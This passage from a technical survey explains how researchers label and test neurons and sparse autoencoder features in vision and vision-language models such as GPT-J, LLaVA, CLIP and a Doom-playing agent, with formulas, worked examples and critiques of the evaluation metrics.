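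To test whether the matrix already translates patches into something close to words or the translation happens inside GPT-J, they replaced each converted patch with the five nearest tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. They compared these tokens with the image using CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image according to CLIP. The converted patches scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22), while nouns from human captions scored 27.89. The converted patches therefore do not lie near the words for what they show, although the test would miss a meaning stored in some other form.

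To find the neurons that do the translating, they gave each neuron k an attribution score for a word c in the caption:

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value at an image patch, before the non-linear step, and y is the score GPT-J gives the word before converting scores to probabilities. The derivative is the change in y per unit of change in Z. If Z is 2 and y rises by 0.3 per unit, the neuron's attribution score is 0.6, which estimates how far y would fall if Z were zero. The estimate is exact only if y changes linearly with Z. The method is fast because one backward pass computes the scores for all 458,752 neurons.

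Schwettmann and colleagues applied this to COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and object outlines. For each photograph, they took the first noun in the model's caption and kept the 100 neurons with the highest scores. To find the words each neuron promotes, they multiplied its output weights by the matrix that GPT-J uses to score words. One neuron in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the selected neurons had a readable list, meaning at least seven of the top ten tokens were English words of three letters or more.

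The readable lists matched their images better than chance, with a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the lists were shuffled among the images and 23.62 for the model's own captions. GPT-J was trained only on text, so the link between the layer-14 neuron and the word "horses" must come from text. The captions were used only to train the matrix, which learned to convert images into inputs that activate such neurons.

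The comparison with object outlines follows Network Dissection. The neuron's values at the 196 patches form a 14-by-14 map, which Schwettmann and colleagues enlarged to the size of the image, keeping only the area above the 95th percentile as a mask. In all twelve object categories they tested, the selected neurons had a higher IoU than random neurons from the same layers. If the percentile is computed within each image, the mask always covers about ten patches, so its IoU with a horse that fills 30% of the picture cannot exceed 0.17. Such a mask would also exist in pictures without a horse, so a separate check was necessary. It showed that the neurons do respond more to images of particular categories.

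Finally, they ablated neurons in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average and changed the content of the captions. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons as a group, but weaker evidence about any single neuron or its name, because they had used the attribution score to select neurons for their estimated effect on that same noun.

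### Sorting the neurons of LLaVA and InternVL

Xu and colleagues use "multimodal" in yet another sense. They ran 23,000 pairs of images and detailed descriptions through LLaVA-1.5 and for each neuron kept the 50 pairs that activated it most. They rescaled each neuron's activity so that its maximum was 10 and its negative values became 0. A pair counts as visual if the neuron's activity exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, as textual if it exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens, and as multimodal if both are true. If 45 of a neuron's 50 pairs are multimodal, its probability of being a multimodal neuron is 0.9.

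Few neurons fall clearly into one class. In LLaVA-1.5, 5.4% have a probability above 0.8 of being visual, 14.2% of being textual and 5.5% of being multimodal. Another 5.7% are "unknown", with little activity on either kind of token. That leaves about 69% without a clear class, about the same share as in InternVL 2.5, a newer model. The thresholds also matter a lot, since five active patches out of 576 are less than 1% of the image.

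The rule does not check whether the image and the text activate the neuron for the same reason. Xu and colleagues found that they usually do in the examples they examined. One neuron responds to doughnuts in the image and to the word "doughnuts", and another responds to zebras in the image and to words such as "walking" and "standing". But the researchers also show a multimodal neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

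Neurons that are clearly multimodal are most common in the late layers of both models. In GPT-J, most of the neurons with high attribution scores were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The two findings are compatible because a neuron can promote the word "horse" while GPT-J processes the image but be inactive when GPT-J processes the word.

To describe the neurons automatically, Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, five of each neuron's top 20 samples, with patches made visible in proportion to the neuron's activity. This alteration was important because GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings when given five ordinary photographs of rooms, but correctly answered "lamps" when given the altered ones.

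They then tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity on five other samples from the top 20. For images, they used Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines the objects named in a text prompt, and assigned 1 to patches inside the outline and 0 to the rest. For text, GPT-4o predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activity, averaged over image and text for multimodal neurons. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write descriptions from random samples instead of the top ones. The table gives the average scores for 800 clearly classified neurons of each type.

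| Neurons | LLaVA, top samples | LLaVA, random samples | InternVL, top samples | InternVL, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These scores are low. A correlation of 0.16 means that the description accounts for under 3% of the variation in activity, and for visual neurons, descriptions from random samples did almost as well. Some of the examples that Xu and colleagues illustrate score above 0.6, which is far from typical. A correct description can still score low, because Grounded SAM 2 may outline the wrong thing, and an outline of ones and zeros can't match activity that varies within the object.

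Neurons with no visible role still contribute to accuracy. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be "unknown", accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.3%, so the unknown neurons matter less than average.

### From word lists to free descriptions

Network Dissection requires someone to outline every concept in its images in advance. CLIP-Dissect (2023), by Oikarinen and Weng, requires only a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP estimates how well each word fits each image, and the method labels each neuron with the word that best fits the images that activate it. Like Network Dissection, it can only choose labels from a fixed vocabulary.

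Describe-and-Dissect, from the same paper as the polka-dot neuron, does not need a preset list of labels. One model describes the parts of images that activate the neuron, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate labels. An image generator then produces images for each candidate, and the method chooses a label based on how the neuron responds to them.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a loop in which the language model can learn from earlier guesses. It uses one number per image, the channel's average over all positions, so it describes what activates a channel but not where in the image. For each channel, it works as follows.

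1. Measure the channel's response to 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Put the five category names with the strongest responses and five random ones on a list.
2. Have an image generator draw each name, and use the channel's average response to the drawings as the name's score.
3. Show the list to a language model and ask for a new label of one to three words that fits the high scores.
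4. Draw five images of the new label, score it and add it to the list. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.
5. Ask the language model for a label that summarises the three best, score that too, and return the label with the highest score.

The table follows channel 1255 of a 50-layer ResNet trained to classify scenes. It leaves out the seven starting labels with the lowest scores.

| Step | Label | Score |
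|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell (again) | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell (again) | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

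The loop returned "weightlifting", which was not among the ImageNet names. It wasted three of its ten steps on labels already on the list, and after step 3 it stayed with weights and bars. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that staying with one theme can hide a second meaning. "Pool table" had the best score at the start, and the language model followed it up in step 2 with "flat surface". That label scored only 0.11, and the search turned to weights. The network had learned to classify scenes, so the channel might respond to gyms or games rooms, but the language model suggested neither.

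On average, a quarter of the winning labels came from the language model. To compare methods, Zaigrajew and colleagues generated new images of each winning label and calculated the AUC with which the channel's activity separates them from random photographs. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. (The last figure is partly due to a bug in that method's code for transformers.)

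AUC fails one of Oikarinen and colleagues' two tests for labels that are too broad or too narrow, so Zaigrajew and colleagues added a measure that passes both. They correlated a channel's activity on real photographs with how well each photograph fits the label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE averaged only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect, and Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on the two networks trained on scenes. Returning the best ImageNet name without running LINE's loop gave 0.045. The loop therefore finds labels whose generated images activate the channel strongly, but on real photographs these labels are hardly better than the ones it started with.

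### Comparing with images that the neuron ignores

The methods so far can confuse a concept with something that often appears next to it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparse feature that responds to spider webs. Almost all of its top images also contain a spider, and other methods name it "spider" or "garden spider".

Their solution is to pair each top image with a contrast image, the most similar image (according to CLIP) on which the neuron's activity is below its average. If a and b are the CLIP vectors of the two images, each of length 1, the method replaces a by

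v = a − γ (a · b) b,

where a · b measures how similar the two vectors are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose that a vector had only two coordinates, one for spiders and one for webs. An image of a spider in its web might be (0.8, 0.6), and an image of a spider alone (1, 0). Then a · b is 0.8, and with γ = 1 the result is (0, 0.6), so only the web is left. The method adds up these results for the neuron's top 30 images, giving more weight to those with stronger activity, and picks the label whose CLIP vector fits the sum best. For the web feature, that was "spider web".

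The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals in the same landscape. Subtracting them removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", the name of a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". In a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the encoder represented top and contrast images almost identically, full subtraction did worse than no subtraction when the only labels were the eight diagnoses.

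Bouanani and colleagues found that, on ImageNet names, images generated from their labels activated the neurons more strongly than images generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. In a 50-layer ResNet, the average response was 34% of the neuron's maximum, compared with 31% for CLIP-Dissect. The correlation with SigLIP's scores, averaged over four networks, was 24.2% for their labels and 23.7% for CLIP-Dissect's. An older method that fits the neuron's whole range of activity reached 27.6%. As with LINE, the gain is clearest on generated images.

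### One model as labeller and judge

In Bouanani and colleagues' study, a CLIP model finds the contrast images and chooses the label, and SigLIP, a similar model, scores the result. Some of the features they examine also come from a CLIP model. If these models make the same mistake, a wrong label can get a high score without anyone noticing.

CLIP's sensitivity to writing could lead a CLIP-based method to mislabel a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to the printed word "pizza" but not to food. CLIP probably scores pictures of the word as similar to the label "pizza", so the method would choose that label, and a judge that also reads the writing would accept it. Both would mistake the neuron for a food detector, and only a person looking at the images, or a test using pizzas without writing, would reveal the error.

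LINE searched for labels with the same image generator that the benchmark used to test them, which could have inflated its score. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, and the correlation on real photographs stayed about the same. So the shared generator explains a small part of LINE's lead over the other methods. This check does not cover concepts that both generators draw badly, which may be common in fields such as medicine.

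The GPT-J study is less circular. Schwettmann and colleagues also used CLIP in their evaluation, but the neurons they studied came from a model that contained no part of CLIP, and they compared the neurons' maps with outlines of objects as well.

### Removing the named object

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested labels by taking real photographs that strongly activate a channel and using an image-editing model to remove the labeled concept. The edit should leave everything else the same, so the channel's activity should drop if the label is right. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another brought the activity of the matching channels close to zero. Removing a barometer also reduced its channel's activity.

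This is a better test than generating new images, because each photograph serves as its own comparison and no model has to judge whether the label fits. But it depends on the editing model interpreting the label correctly, and the model sometimes left the object in place or changed other things. For one channel, activity rose in one of six photographs after the edit. The edited images also sometimes had a different resolution, which could lower the activity by itself, and Zaigrajew and colleagues saw this when they ran the test on more images. They therefore recommend checking the edits by eye and present examples instead of an overall success rate.

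Even a perfect edit would not show how broad the label should be. Removing the steam train also removes a vehicle, a large dark object and a cloud of smoke, so a channel that responds to any of these would lose activity too. Removing an ordinary train from another photograph would help to distinguish these possibilities. A control in which the editing model removes a different object of similar size would also help, since any drop in activity there would come from the editing.

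## Sparse autoencoder features tested against concept annotations

Single neurons in models such as LLaVA-1.5 are often hard to interpret, possibly because a network can spread one concept over many channels. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of channels that may represent a concept, and they can score these features against labels as they do single channels.

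### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector x that a trained model computes at one layer and rewrites it as a combination of a few features. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec f + b.

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. The result f lists how active each feature is. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the vector, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training leaves the original model unchanged and minimises

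‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activities. No labels are involved.

Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this limit across a whole batch, so one image can use more features than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examines a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which at most 256 are active on a token.

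Suppose a layer has only two channels. The first responds to strawberries and traffic lights, and the second to bricks and traffic lights. An autoencoder with three features could learn the directions (1, 0) for strawberries, (0, 1) for bricks and (0.6, 0.8) for traffic lights. Let b be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. A patch showing a traffic light gives x = (1.3, 1.5), and its dot products with the three directions give activities of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With K = 1, only the traffic-light feature stays active. The decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of 0.02.

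The other two features could reconstruct x exactly, as 1.3 of strawberry plus 1.5 of brick. If the autoencoder uses the penalty instead of TopK, the choice between this reconstruction and the traffic-light one depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.28 and the traffic-light one 0.22, so training favours the traffic light. At λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.028 and 0.039, so training favours strawberry plus brick. The features therefore depend partly on a setting that the researcher chooses.

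*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction cannot reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. Even with a sparsity constraint, an autoencoder trained on photographs in which every spider sits in a web is not rewarded for learning separate features for spiders and webs.

### A score that needs no labels

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. A separate pretrained encoder turns each image into a vector, and the similarity s of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. If aₙ is the weight that image n gets from the feature's activity, the score is the weighted average

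MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

over all pairs of different images. It lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a feature has activity 1 on each of two dog photographs and 0.2 on a photograph of a lamp. If the dog photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the lamp photograph, the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 1.4, or 0.67. If the lamp activated the feature as strongly as the dogs, the score would fall to 0.37.

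The score does not indicate what the feature detects. A feature that responds to half of all dogs can score as high as one that responds to all of them. A perfect detector of animals will usually score lower than a detector of pugs, because animals look less alike than pugs do.

The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average similarity between images from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 categories. It was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2, another vision-language model, and 0.07 with DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. A feature that was active on random photographs would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP. In their comparison, CLIP gave the highest scores whichever model the features came from.

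### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which has 80 object categories. For each image, they took the classification token's vector from the last layer of CLIP or of DINOv2, an older relative of DINOv3. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on these vectors, with 128 to 4,096 features each. Each vector describes a whole image, so the test can show that a feature is associated with spotted breasts but not where the spots are.

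A feature counts as present in an image if its activity is above zero. The simplest match for an attribute is the feature with the highest F1 score. F1 is one of the few measures that pass the missing-label and extra-label tests. But a concept is sometimes split among several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match attributes to small groups of features.

Suppose images 1 to 4 show birds with yellow heads. Feature A is active on images 1 and 2, and feature B on images 3, 4 and 5. Alone, A has an F1 of 0.67 and B has an F1 of 0.57. If activity in either feature counts as predicting a yellow head, the pair covers images 1 to 5 and reaches 0.89. The procedure picks the best single feature, removes the images it explains, and picks the feature that best fits the remaining ones, repeating until F1 no longer rises or the group has three members. It works best when each choice favours precision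 over recall, because later features can cover the missing images.

Joining features with "or" suits a concept that has split into kinds, each with its own feature. In Klotz and colleagues' own example, a striped belly is represented by one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Joining these with "or" doesn't work, because it would also include images of plain bellies.

Their matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. Larger dictionaries get more matches by chance, so to compare sizes, they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

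### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the object. One feature matched "sports ball", but its top four images were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures with one attribute changed, such as a solid breast made spotted, and 2,534 pairs of COCO photographs with one kind of object removed.

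The editing was unreliable. People rejected 36% of the COCO pairs that an automatic check had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. People checked every COCO pair in the final set, but not every bird pair, and about 10% of the unchecked bird pairs may be faulty.

For each pair, a matched group of features gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The perturbation score is the average for the added attributes minus the average for the removed ones. If the group for the added attribute switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 10, its average is 0.5. If the group for the removed attribute switches off in 40 pairs and never on, its average is −0.4, and the score is 0.9 out of a possible 2. For COCO, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

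Klotz and colleagues also checked the feature groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed. These groups switched in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the bird pictures. They consider these rates low, but 21% is a lot for an edit meant to change a single attribute.

### Where the scores disagree

Klotz and colleagues tested the measures by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity. They included three existing measures: the monosemanticity score; the feature monosemanticity score, which uses labels to test how well features predict attributes; and CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original vectors are still neighbours in the sparse ones.

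| Measure | Uses labels | Untrained autoencoder | Random activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | yes | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| Perturbation score | yes | near zero | near zero |
| Monosemanticity score | no | little change | little change |
| Feature monosemanticity score | yes | little change on birds, lower on COCO | little change on birds, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | no | higher | lower |

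An untrained autoencoder would thus score about as well as the trained ones, or even better, on the two annotation-free measures. The encoder's geometry probably explains part of this. If any two bird photographs are already similar, the average similarity will be high whatever the feature does. An untrained autoencoder's features are also random directions in a space that CLIP has learned, so similar images tend to activate the same features.

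Scores that use labels can disagree too. On the bird photographs, the matching score of TopK autoencoders kept rising up to 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked early, then dropped sharply. On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features, after which the perturbation score fell for most designs. Across all autoencoders trained on CLIP, the two scores rose together on the bird photographs. On COCO, they were nearly unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features. Larger dictionaries contain more features that happen to follow a label, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so the best size depends on the model.

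Groups of features matched concepts better than single features did in every design, but how well they matched depended on which features were grouped. With up to ten features per concept, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 256 features had a baseline-corrected score of 0.34 on COCO when the group was chosen with the step-by-step procedure, and 0.08 when it consisted of the ten individually best features.

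On the bird photographs, all the autoencoders trained on CLIP scored well below a linear probe trained on the original vectors with the labels, so they recovered only part of the information about the attributes. But some failures come from the labels. A match for "orange upperparts" found orange birds whose colour was mostly on the underparts. The match for purple underparts found no birds with purple underparts, probably because they are rare in the collection. Features without a match may also represent backgrounds or other unlabelled things.

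### Image features and text features

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on image patches and text tokens together, at four layers of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among the features with both a visual and a verbal meaning at layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They attribute the low visual score to ordinary autoencoders treating patches as independent tokens, with no information about which patches belong to the same object. For example, a feature for a park bench was also active on grass.

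The gap is hard to interpret without a baseline. SigLIP2, a successor of SigLIP, was used to score similarity for both images and texts. If its scores are higher for two random captions than for two random image regions, text features will score higher even if they are no more uniform in meaning than image features.

To fix this problem, Liao and colleagues first divide each image into regions by grouping patches that attend to each other and lie close together. They then add two penalties to the training loss. Both use s_gj, the strength of feature j in region g, which is the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activities there. The first penalty averages (Σ_g s_gj)² over the features, which discourages features that cover several regions. Before averaging, a feature with strength 1 in two regions adds 4, while two features with strength 1 in one region each add a total of 2.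 The second penalty sums s_gj over the features in a region, which favors features shared by patches in the same region. One feature active at 1 on four patches adds 2, while four features active at 1 on one patch each add a total of 4.

At layer 15, the average IoU between a feature's active patches and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The penalties use these same regions, which no person marked, so the increase mostly confirms that the training worked. In a separate comparison, the feature overlap between patches in the same region was 0.153 with both penalties and 0.199 with neither, although the second penalty was meant to increase it.

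The monosemanticity scores are also mixed. The table shows layer 15.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | With region penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Features with both meanings | 68.1% | 40.4% |
| Their image score | 0.492 | 0.518 |
| Their text score | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Share of them whose two meanings agree | 32.2% | 34.8% |
| Features with only a visual meaning | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| Their image score | 0.479 | 0.441 |

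Liao and colleagues emphasise the gains among features with both visual and verbal meanings, but far fewer features have both after the change, so some of the gain may reflect which features remained in the group. The average image score over all features with a visual meaning falls from about 0.49 to 0.47, and the share of interpretable features whose visual and verbal meanings agree falls from 22% to 14%. The image score rises in both groups only at layer 5.

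The number of features counted as multimodal depends on the similarity threshold. Lanza and colleagues looked at the first 5,000 features of their LLaVA-NeXT autoencoder and found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal ones. They called a feature multimodal if its visual and textual descriptions had a similarity above 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features, and 0.9 only 23.

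### Deleting features from a classifier

Filus and Pokuciński developed a score that needs neither labels nor a second encoder. They describe each image by the set of sparse features active on it, counting a feature as active when it exceeds its average activity in training. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share divided by the number active on either, which is IoU applied to sets of features. A feature's coherence score is the average similarity of the images that activate it. A feature for bird wings should score well because beaks and feathers usually accompany wings. But if a concept is split into ten features that always appear together, those features raise each other's scores.

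In July 2026, they reported a deletion test on 18 autoencoders for each of three models. They trained a linear probe to recognise the Mini-ImageNet categories from sparse features, set the N features with the largest weights for a category to zero, and measured how far accuracy on that category fell. The table gives the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the loss of accuracy.

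| Model | Features deleted | Coherence score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The coherence score did better than the monosemanticity score for CLIP, where the geometry of the vectors distorts the monosemanticity score most, and usually slightly worse for the other two. However, the autoencoders differed in K, the number of active features, which was 10, 32 or 64. Deleting one of 10 active features removes more information than deleting one of 64, and TopK autoencoders with small K also had higher coherence scores. K alone could therefore produce part of the correlation. Comparing autoencoders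 with the same K would help rule this out.

The test also measures only the probe, since CLIP was never run with a feature removed. The results show how concentrated the information about a category is in the sparse features, but not whether CLIP uses those features.

### Are these the model's own features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. If the autoencoder uncovered the features the model really uses, the runs should have produced the same ones. Features also differed between runs across three language models and two datasets. Autoencoders with ReLU and the λ penalty were more stable than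 TopK autoencoders, even at equal sparsity.

According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible, so good performance does not show which set of features is right. How the features relate to each other also depends partly on the autoencoder's design. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained several types of autoencoder on the same small language model. Types with few free parameters produced nearly perpendicular directions for features that are active together, while types with more free parameters allowed those features to overlap.

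Paulo and Belrose still regard the features as a practical way to break up a model's activity, though not as a complete list of what the model uses. Counting shared features may also exaggerate the disagreement between runs. If one run learns "dog" and another learns "small dog" and "large dog", the runs share none of these three features but contain much the same information. Zhao and colleagues build on such relations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, so that "truck" and "jeep" can both belong to "vehicle". Counting exaggerates the disagreement only if groups of features correspond between runs, and accepting this explanation means giving up the idea that each feature is a basic unit of the model.

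*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for how readable features are fail to separate trained models from models with random weights. A random network still tends to give similar inputs similar vectors, so an autoencoder can find readable patterns that come from the data rather than from training. A high readability score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept.

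More demanding tests might show a difference that the automatic scores miss. Klotz and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their two measures detected an untrained autoencoder where the monosemanticity score did not. But their untrained autoencoder received vectors from a trained CLIP or DINOv2. Testing whether the matched concepts come from the model's training would require training an autoencoder on vectors from an image encoder with random weights, then scoring it against the same labels and edited pictures.

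Supporters also have evidence that changing a feature changes what the model writes. Lanza and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person while forcing one feature to a value of 60, nearly 20 times the average activity of a feature. They tried one visual, one textual and one multimodal feature, and the stories changed, generally more when the prompt included an image. Setting a feature that high shows that its direction can affect the output, but it is only weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength. A random direction increased by the same amount would have been a useful control.

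## An agent with one channel per word, trained with and without labels

A designer can decide in advance which channel belongs to which word, instead of searching for a matching feature after training, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) built an agent this way to move through rooms of the video game Doom, and trained it both with and without location labels. The agent has three convolutional layers and knows about two dozen words, so it is far smaller than current vision-language models. Its small size makes it possible to trace how a word becomes attached to a channel when no label marks the object.

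### Two tasks and four held-out words

Each episode takes place in one room with five objects, drawn from torches, pillars, keycards, skull keys and suits of armor in various colours and sizes. The agent sees the room from its own position, and at each step it moves forward, turns left, turns right or answers. In the Easy setting, the objects stand in a row in front of the agent. In the Hard setting, everything starts in a random place, so the agent may have to look around first.

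The agent has two tasks, following instructions such as "Go to the blue torch" and answering questions such as "What color is the keycard?" with one word. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. It earns 1 point for reaching the right object or giving the right answer, and a smaller reward for each step closer to the object in an instruction. Training also compares its answers directly with the correct ones.

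The agent "without labels" still gets some information about location, because its reward depends on where the target stands. Removing the bonus for getting closer to the target lowered accuracy in the Easy setting only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82 on instructions and from 0.53 to 0.49 on questions.

Chaplot and colleagues kept "red" and "pillar" out of the training instructions, and "blue" and "torch" out of the training questions. Each of the 28 test instructions contains "red" or "pillar", and each of the eight test questions contains "blue" or "torch". The agent has met "pillar" in questions like "What color is the pillar?", and it now has to walk to one. (The held-out words can still occur as answers, so the agent does learn to say "blue".)

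An agent can get some of the instruction test right without knowing "red" or "pillar", because 25 of the 28 instructions contain another informative word that it knows from its training instructions. For example, an agent told to go to the red torch will sometimes be right if it ignores "red" and walks to any torch. The only exceptions are "pillar", "red object" and "red pillar". Chaplot and colleagues also trained an agent on instructions alone, without labels, so it never saw "red" or "pillar". It still scored 0.63, compared with 0.20 for picking one of the five objects at random.

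### How a sentence selects channels

The last convolutional layer has one channel for each word in the vocabulary. The listed instructions and questions contain 22 different words, 13 of which name an object type, a colour or a size. The other nine are words like "go" and "the", which also have channels.

Let F_c(p) be the value of channel c at position p, and let w_c be 1 if word c occurs in the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The agent multiplies each channel by its w_c, which switches off the channels of all words that are absent from the sentence. Chaplot and colleagues call this step gated attention. The agent then adds up the remaining channels and turns the sum into weights over the positions:

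a(p) = softmax over positions of Σ_c w_c F_c(p).

The result a is an attention map, but the agent computes it by adding channels, whereas a transformer uses queries and keys. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives this map, the answer scores, the time step and a marker for the type of task, but not the channels themselves.

To answer a question, the agent goes back to all the channels, including those it had switched off, and multiplies each by the attention map. This is the spatial attention step. A second gate then multiplies each channel by a weight s_c, which a recurrent network computes after reading the whole sentence in order. Summing over the positions gives a score for each possible answer:

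z_c = s_c Σ_p a(p) F_c(p).

A softmax over the words turns these scores into probabilities.

Suppose the instruction is "Go to the blue torch" and the image has only three positions, showing a blue keycard, a green torch and a blue torch. This example omits the channels for "go", "to" and "the", which every instruction switches on.

| | Blue keycard | Green torch | Blue torch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" channel | 2 | 0 | 2 |
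| "Torch" channel | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The blue torch gets most of the weight because both channels are active there. The gap between the weights depends on the range of the channel values. In the main text, the channels are the output of a ReLU, which has no upper limit, but in the appendix they are the output of a sigmoid, which keeps values between 0 and 1. If the active values were 1 instead of 2, the weights would be 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58.

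Suppose the question is "What color is the keycard?" and the image shows a red keycard, a green torch and a bare wall. The "keycard" channel is (2, 0, 0), so the attention weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The "red" channel is also (2, 0, 0), so "red" and "keycard" each contribute 0.79 × 2 = 1.57, while the "green" channel, (0, 2, 0), contributes 0.21. Without the second gate, the agent would therefore be as likely to answer "keycard" as "red". If the gate is 5 for colour words and 0 for all others, the scores are 7.87 for "red", 1.07 for "green" and 0 for the remaining words, and the probability of "red" is 0.99.

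### What ties a channel to its word

In the blue-torch example, the sum would still be (2, 2, 4) if the "blue" channel detected torches and the "torch" channel detected blue things. If an agent were trained only on the phrase "blue torch", its training would not favor either arrangement. The agent could even put the whole sum in one channel and leave the other empty.

Instructions with a single informative word break this symmetry. For "Go to the torch", only the "torch" channel is on. If that channel detected blue things, the weights would be 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, so the agent would be drawn equally to the keycard and the blue torch, and would often walk to the wrong object and lose its reward. The 42 training instructions include one of this kind for each of the 11 informative words they use. The training questions "Which object is red in color?" and "What color is the pillar?" break the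 symmetry for "red" and "pillar".

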